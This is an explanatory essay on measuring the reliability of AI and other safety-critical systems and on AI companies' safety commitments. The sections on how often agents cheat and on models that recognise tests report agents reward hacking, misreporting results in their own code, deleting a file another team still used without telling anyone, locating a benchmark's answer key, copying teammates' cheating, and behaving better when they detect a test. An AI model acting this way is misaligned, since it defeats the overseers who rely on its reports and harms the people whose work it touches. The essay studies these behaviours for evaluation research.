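Regulators often want the critical systems of an aircraft to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the classic argument that testing can't show such low failure rates. It considers a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before failing. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

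Engineers had hoped to do better by tracking a program's failure rate as they fixed its bugs. Butler and Finelli try this with data from an experiment in which the share of inputs that made one program fail fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, each repair would cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, and the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But a bug has to cause a failure before anyone can fix it, and the 23rd bug would do so so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

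Butler and Finelli do identify a case where testing is practical, which is slow systems. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it much faster than real time is impractical. If a system received only one input a day and a test took a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. AI agents are somewhere in between. A company can run thousands of copies in parallel on simulated tasks, and 30 million trials, enough to show fewer than one leak a day at 10 million daily tasks, are probably affordable. But someone also has to determine whether each trial ended in a leak, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

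Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he expects that doing so won't be practical in every case. He also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His position is compatible with Butler and Finelli's, because they object to quantifying extremely low failure rates, not to measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000.

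Butler and Finelli also argue that no experiment can show whether formal verification or another technique is better at producing software that fails less than once in a billion hours, because nobody could observe enough failures to compare them. They conclude that engineers have to choose between methods by extrapolating or by reasoning without experiments. They reach the same conclusion about running several versions of a program and taking a vote, which achieves such rates only if the versions fail independently.

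### Driverless cars

Fatal car crashes are also rare, with roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

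Showing that driverless cars are better takes longer still. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have about 44 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 55 for human drivers. Such a count typically varies by six or seven through chance alone, so the difference becomes convincing at roughly 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the 5-billion-mile figure to RAND and cites a calculation by the company Mobileye that an improvement of 99.9% would take 30 billion miles to show. It criticises both calculations for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

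*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths before autonomous cars went on sale. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the average rate for human drivers, one or two deaths would occur over that distance, so even this record can't show much about the risk of death.

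Injuries are far more common than deaths. Fortune's figure of 2.29 million injuries in 2013 is one every 1.3 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet does no worse than human drivers. Waymo's record is therefore much more informative about injuries than about deaths. The company reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, which is strong evidence that its cars are safer in those cities. Applying this evidence to deaths also requires assuming that whatever prevents serious injuries prevents deaths, which is plausible but not established by the mileage.

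Most of these miles also came from carrying passengers, after the company had decided that the cars were safe enough. So Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would not be available in advance. The software keeps changing too, and miles that an older version drove are strictly evidence about that version, so after each update it is unclear how much of the record still applies.

### Conformal prediction

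A confidence bound describes how often a system fails overall. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, instead gives each output a margin of error, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the underlying model works.

Suppose that the company adds a filter that labels outgoing documents "ordinary" or "confidential". For each document, a neural network gives both labels a misfit score, which is high if the label seems wrong. To calibrate the filter, the company takes 99 documents that it did not use in training, asks people for the correct labels, and records the misfit score of each correct label. It then sorts these 99 scores and uses the 95th smallest as a threshold $q$. For a new document, the filter keeps every label with a misfit score of at most $q$. This set of labels $C(X)$ may contain one label, both or neither. If $Y$ is the correct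 label for document $X$, then

$$\Pr\left[\,Y \in C(X)\,\right] \ge 0.95.$$

The guarantee follows from ranking the new document's score for its correct label together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new document is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The filter drops the correct label only if its score is above $q$, which puts it in the top five ranks, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the filter will then often keep both labels, which isn't much use.

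The assumption that the new document is no different in kind from the others is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the 100 documents is equally likely, which is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. If the customer starts a new line of business, or an attacker rewrites confidential documents to look ordinary, the assumption fails and nothing supports the 95% figure.

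Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all documents. If only 2% of documents are confidential, the filter could label every document "ordinary" and still be right 98% of the time. The company can fix this by calibrating on 99 confidential documents. The filter will then recognise at least 95% of confidential documents, though it may still miss every merger plan if merger plans are rare among them. Calibrating on merger plans alone would fix that, but each group needs its own calibration data. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, a method that guaranteed coverage for every individual document would have to return sets too large to be useful.

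This matters most where each case is important in itself. *Science of Safe AI* notes that every new patient may differ from the patients in a medical system's training data. A doctor who is told that a system is right for 95% of patients still doesn't know whether a particular patient belongs to a group for which it is usually wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 documents in each set, about one set in ten gives a filter whose true coverage is below 92%. Guaranteeing a low failure rate takes a lot of data, as it does in ordinary testing. To guarantee that the filter misses at most 1 confidential document in 10,000, the company would have to calibrate it on at least 9,999 confidential documents.

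### Provable probabilistic safety

Some researchers think that developers should stop trying to prove that AI systems never fail and prove limits on their failure rates instead. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, make this case for AI that controls a car, a robot or another physical machine. Write $x$ for a scenario, such as one journey, $P$ for the distribution of scenarios the machine will meet, and $f(x)$ for 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is to prove that

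$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[f(x)\right] < \theta,$$

and then to keep improving the machine and lowering the threshold $\theta$. They suggest $10^{-9}$ per hour for aircraft and $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle goods. For driverless cars, they cite a crash rate that half the respondents in a survey would accept.

Their argument against the stricter goal is that the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and that proofs which try to cover them all take too long or force the machine to be far too cautious. This seems right for cars on public roads. Another driver can hit a stationary car, so the claim that a car never crashes in any scenario is false. They also reject ordinary testing in simulators, because a simulator differs from the real world and can make a machine look much safer than it is.

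When failures are too rare to observe, a standard way for developers to show that a system meets a limit on its failure rate is to simulate dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. For example, if a child runs out from behind a van on one journey in a million, and the tester puts this event into half of the simulated journeys, each resulting crash counts as two millionths of a crash. A few thousand simulations can then estimate a risk that would take many millions of real journeys to measure. But the estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-a-million figure, and it leaves out any dangerous scenario the tester didn't think of.

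Dalrymple and colleagues also accept proven limits on probabilities. They disagree with He and colleagues mainly about how to describe the world. He and colleagues object that explicit assumptions, such as a minimum braking rate, make machines too cautious. They would rather represent the environment as a distribution, possibly one that generative AI has learned from data. For people who may react to the machine or try to defeat it, they would assume the worst reasonable behaviour. This avoids the 200-metre gap that a proof covering icy roads would require, but people can no longer read the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a trained simulator that nobody can inspect one step above having no world model.

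He and colleagues rate their approach as reliable as a proof that covers every scenario. That rating is too generous, because the approach allows some failures even when everything goes to plan, and its limit holds only if $P$ matches the conditions the machine will meet. The approach is clearly practical for a warehouse robot, which needs 30,000 trials without a failure to meet its threshold. The items keep arriving from the same suppliers, and a dropped item costs little.

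### How often AI agents cheat

The largest public comparison of misbehaviour by AI agents comes from the security company Gray Swan. In December 2026 it published results for 20 models on how often they reward hack, meaning they cheat to make a task look complete. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

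These numbers are averages over Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, weighted equally, and most tasks that customers give to agents probably offer less temptation to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% therefore doesn't mean that customers should expect cheating in 8 of every 1,000 tasks. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. A model could get about that score by always cheating in one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating occasionally in all 25, and the two patterns would need very different safeguards.

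Repeating the same scenarios does little to show how a model would behave in new ones. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. More repetitions would measure a model's behaviour in these 25 scenarios more accurately, but would provide no information about a 26th. Even if the 25 were a random sample of all possible scenarios and a model cheated in none of them, it might still cheat in up to 11% of the others.

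The results are much more useful for comparing models. All the models faced the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the contents of its tests private so that developers can't train on them. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be sampling error.

A model has a cheating rate only for a given set of tasks, and results on other tests show how strongly the rate depends on the choice of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had the same score on Gray Swan's test, but on another benchmark, described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability tests,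 according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The rate also depends on what other agents are doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. When it showed that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% did. Most agents still copied the teammate's work when it was marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

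So a company that tests agents one at a time may measure close to the 2% and then deploy them in teams where the 44% applies. Vaid's result also undermines the rule of three, which assumes independent trials. If agents copy each other, a thousand runs with a shared record may provide little more information than a few separate runs, and a single failure in operation can lead to hundreds.

Both automated tools and people can also miss cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search records of past tests and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed others, so its figures show what the tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed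 to be faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Ordinary testing counts failures, so a test that produces none gives only the bound of $3/n$. Developers of language models can do better by measuring how close each trial came to failing. For a given question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words in a particular harmful answer gives the chance that the model would produce it, even if that chance is one in ten billion.

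Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated the chance of a harmful response for each question in a small sample, then looked at how quickly this chance rises among the riskiest questions. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the method works:

| Share of questions at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
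|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-10}$ | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-5}$ | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 24% | forecast |

In this example, the exponent halves each time the questions become ten times rarer, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. A test with 1,000 questions would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but a service that answers millions of questions a day would produce several. The statistics of extreme values explain why the riskiest cases in a large sample often follow a simple pattern like this.

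When Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against much larger sets of questions, the method worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk, which is crude compared with an ordinary measurement but far better than learning nothing from a test that finds no failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the chance of outputs that small language models produce less than once in 100,000 random inputs. Their best method searched for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrected the estimate for that selection, as in the example of the child and the van.

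These methods extrapolate from a sample to larger numbers of the same kind of question. The pattern in the sample no longer applies if users discover a new kind of question, or if an attacker looks for the one question in a trillion that works. An agent's task may also involve hundreds of steps, so multiplying the probabilities of single words doesn't give the chance of a harmful result. The developer has to run the whole task repeatedly, which limits how small a probability anyone can measure.

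### Models that recognise tests

All of these estimates assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Unlike a car's brakes, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

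peralice tested this directly by adding one sentence to a task, which informed the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without the sentence. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%. peralice calls the result tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial environment. On an ordinary programming task with a flaw that a model could exploit, Fable 5.2 still cheated. So the model may have learned to avoid cheating in situations that look like traps without becoming more honest elsewhere.

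Suppose that the email agent recognises 90% of its trials as tests and never leaks in those. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean trials provide information about real use, and the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the agent recognises every test, the trials provide no information about real use, however many the company runs. The company usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises. Recognition could also make the estimate too high, if a model misbehaves because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake.

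Some models go further and identify the particular test. MIRI describes an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to find answers by searching the web. In 18 runs, it worked out which benchmark the question came from and looked for the answer key. It succeeded in two of those runs.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real tasks. They can also monitor the agent in operation, where there is no test to recognise. But operating records are available only after the system has been deployed, as with driverless cars, so customers suffer the failures that provide the information.

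### Estimates from expert judgment

The probability of an event that has never happened can't be estimated by counting past failures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch even though they had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that decision-makers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments, and that they can't avoid this when doing nothing also carries risks.

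Experts can make such judgments more systematically by breaking the event into steps. For a cyberattack with AI, they might estimate how many groups will attempt one in a year, how much an AI model improves their chance of success, and how much damage a successful attack does. Malcolm Murray and colleagues tried part of this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study that gave experts a model's results on a hacking benchmark and asked them for probabilities. Separating the steps shows where experts disagree and lets them update the whole estimate when they get new evidence about one step.

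It can also make a guess look like a measurement. Suppose a risk is the product of four numbers, and the experts' estimate of each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of nine. If all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 81. A reported risk of 2.4% is then compatible with almost anything from a negligible risk to a very serious one.

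Experts differ by at least this much about the largest risks. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with outstanding forecasting records was 0.38%. The two groups discussed their reasons for months, but their estimates barely converged.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. Other respondents were asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and they gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. These estimates are good evidence that many researchers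 take the risk seriously, but they aren't precise enough to decide whether a system meets a threshold of 1% or 5%.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can give a much smaller probability than any survey. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroys the Earth. But the chance that physicists have made a mistake in such a calculation is higher than that.

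Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this reply into a formula. A risk calculation gives the probability of failure if the argument behind it is sound. The probability that people actually need is

$$P(\text{fail}) = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound}).$$

Suppose that a report puts the chance of an accident at $10^{-9}$, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is unsound, and that an accident would happen in a tenth of those cases. The total is

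$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-4}.$$

That is 100,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Reducing the chance of a mistake would therefore matter far more than making the calculation more precise, which would barely change the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake seems a reasonable assumption for a scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for an earlier accelerator in New York, which put the risk of a disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be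 about 0.3%. The analysis did have a significant flaw. It used the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but people can only ever observe a planet that has survived. The accelerator ran for five years before anyone noticed and corrected the flaw, and the corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

The weak point of the formula is $P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unsound})$, as Ord and colleagues admit. An argument can be wrong even though its conclusion is true. If an accident would follow in only one in a million of the cases where the argument fails, the total is 2 in a billion, which is hardly different from the report's figure. The result of $10^{-4}$ therefore shows that a very small estimate needs a separate reason to think that nothing terrible happens if the argument fails, but it is not a measurement. There is such a reason for dropping a pencil, since nobody can think of a way it would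 destroy the world, but it is easy to think of several ways for things to go wrong with an AI agent that has access to a company's files.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, since a mistake in one is unlikely to coincide with a mistake in another. The later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider did this. It argued that black holes would evaporate; that if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge; and that if they could lose it, they would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers still see.

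The formula applies to statistical estimates as well. Suppose the email agent completes its 30,000 trials without a leak, but there is a 10% chance that the trials don't resemble real use, in which case 1 task in 100 leads to a leak. That possibility alone adds 1 in 1,000 to the expected leak rate, ten times the limit the company claims.

It also applies to formal guarantees. A proof sets $P(\text{fail} \mid \text{sound})$ to zero, which leaves

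$$P(\text{fail}) = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound}).$$

Here "unsound" has to include every way in which the proof might not apply to the real system. Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those in the calculation, the model and the background theory. A proof checker almost eliminates mistakes in the calculation. This is a real advantage, as they cite studies of hospitals in which 1–2% of the doses given were wrong. But it does nothing about mistakes in the model or the theory. When American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954, it had a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, which flawless arithmetic would not have corrected. The bug that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found in the official RISC-V model was also a mistake in the model.

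Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the customer's installation has an unnoticed route around the email gateway, and that a tenth of outside messages would take it. The expected share of messages that leave without approval is then 1 in 10,000, although the theorem allows none. This is an average over what the customer doesn't know. The share is zero in 999 of 1,000 such installations and 10% in the remaining one. An afternoon spent looking for other routes out of the network would reduce the risk more than a second proof about the gateway.

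## Declared commitments and safety cases

Neither a proof about the gateway nor a measured leak rate obliges the company to look for other routes out of a customer's network, so outsiders depend on its commitments for that. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these documents, developers of the most capable AI models describe how they plan to manage the models' risks. Most such plans are voluntary.

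### The parts of a commitment

A commitment of this kind has a trigger that brings it into force, a measure that shows whether the trigger has occurred, and an action the company promises to take in response. Someone has to judge whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company has taken the promised action. A revision clause sets out how the company may change the commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has all of these parts. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. One of its triggers is the automation of AI research, because AI systems that speed up AI development could very quickly bring about every other danger the policy covers.

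| Part | The commitment on automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation |
| Measure | Progress at double the normal rate, which Anthropic may either observe or expect |
| Promised action | Ambitious security projects, full logs of critical AI development, alignment tests, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and public reports that outsiders review |
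| Judge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
| Revision | These two propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors |

Doubling the rate squares the yearly increase in scale. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. At double the rate, a year brings two such increases, or $9 \times 9 = 81$. In general, an acceleration by a factor of $k$ turns the ninefold increase into $9^k$. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

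Anthropic commits to delaying development, though not to stopping it, in two situations that both depend on its competitors. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses this threshold, and it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. For other situations, the policy makes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That argument is reasonable, but making the commitments depend on competitors makes a breach hard to detect, because outsiders don't know what evidence Anthropic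 has about them.

The revision clause is also weak. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the changes, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

### What a declaration can establish

Publishing a standard lets others notice when a company falls short of it. An Anthropic employee who finds gaps in the promised logs can point to the policy and report the problem anonymously, and the company promises to protect anyone who does. Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so Anthropic could pass it and still have a dangerous model.

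A declaration can also give staff and customers grounds to punish bad conduct. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that many of the company's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Presumably, some of these people would leave if Anthropic abandoned the practice. But staff and customers can punish a breach only if they can recognise one, and it's hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to make "a strong argument".

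Promises with a date and a test are easier to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for January 1, 2027. It wanted to be at least as good at finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives October 6 as the completion date, after a comparison between an automated system and bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific, but Anthropic chose the test and graded the result. It also describes its roadmap goals as public goals, not hard commitments.

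Establishing that a system meets the standard requires a proof, a measurement or an expert's inspection. A declaration cannot establish this, because the logs may exist but contain nothing useful, and a company may sincerely believe in safeguards that an attacker can get around in an hour.

### Promises to governments

Seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which someone would need in order to run a stolen copy of a model. The average score for that was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

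A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Some of the 11 may have protected their weights well. But the public couldn't distinguish them from companies that had done nothing, so the promise gave people little reason to feel safer. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

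At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including many of the same ones, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues later scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so part of the shortfall was common to all twelve. Stelling and colleagues scored the documents, not whether companies followed them, whereas the scores for the White House commitments were based on evidence of conduct.

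### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The changelog lists changes in both directions:

| Version | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | No more tests fixed in advance, and full assessments after six months of improvements instead of three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
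| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | A threshold for help with the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors do | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap |
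| 3.2 (April 2026) | – | The trust can demand an outside review |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Anthropic has to disclose that it has redacted something |

Several of the weaker rules have sensible explanations. For example, tests written years in advance can miss new dangers, and Anthropic found that assessments every three months left its staff too little time to improve their methods. The timing of version 2.2 is more concerning. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, so theft by an employee would add little to the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard only eight days before putting it into force for its new model, Claude Opus 4. A rule doesn't restrain a company much if the company can relax it shortly before it applies.

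Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the largest change. An earlier version allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, with temporary measures if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 replaced this rule with the recommendations to the industry and the two conditional promises to delay.

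Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A threshold met by expectation

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by a factor of less than 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible.

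METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than 2" accurately described the estimate, but few readers would have guessed 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

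In October, METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, a year at these rates would bring an increase of between 17-fold and 729-fold. METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's, but the main problem is that the range is too wide to show whether the speedup is above or below 2.

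On November 10, in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

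The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows this, which is sensible because test results can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for those results would act too late. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size of the expected acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster.

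It's also unclear which rules the declaration brings into force, because Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that crosses it. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic promises reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. But the detailed rules, which give reviewers a nearly unredacted report, are compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold) and the public version leaves out important information.

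METR's reviews have been useful despite its weak formal position. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or to redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff about using the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, so a reader who had only Anthropic's report would have been right to doubt its conclusion.

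### Two companies hold models back

A company's conduct is better evidence when keeping its word costs money. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

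This case shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which a written framework can't show. It doesn't show how good the tests are, because outsiders don't know how narrowly other models have passed, or whether a model that hid its deception better would also have failed.

Anthropic went further on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The Responsible Scaling Policy allows such a pause even when none of its promises to delay applies. Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards rules that he wants all developers to follow, but said that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. However, the threshold for automated research addresses a danger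 that comes mainly from models Anthropic uses internally, and pausing general release doesn't by itself prevent the company from using them.

### The dispute over perplexity

Commitments that bind several companies need a measure that all of them accept. Also on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. As a yardstick, they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ words, its perplexity is

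$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. The number is precise and easy to compute, and companies can compare results if they use the same text and count words in the same way.

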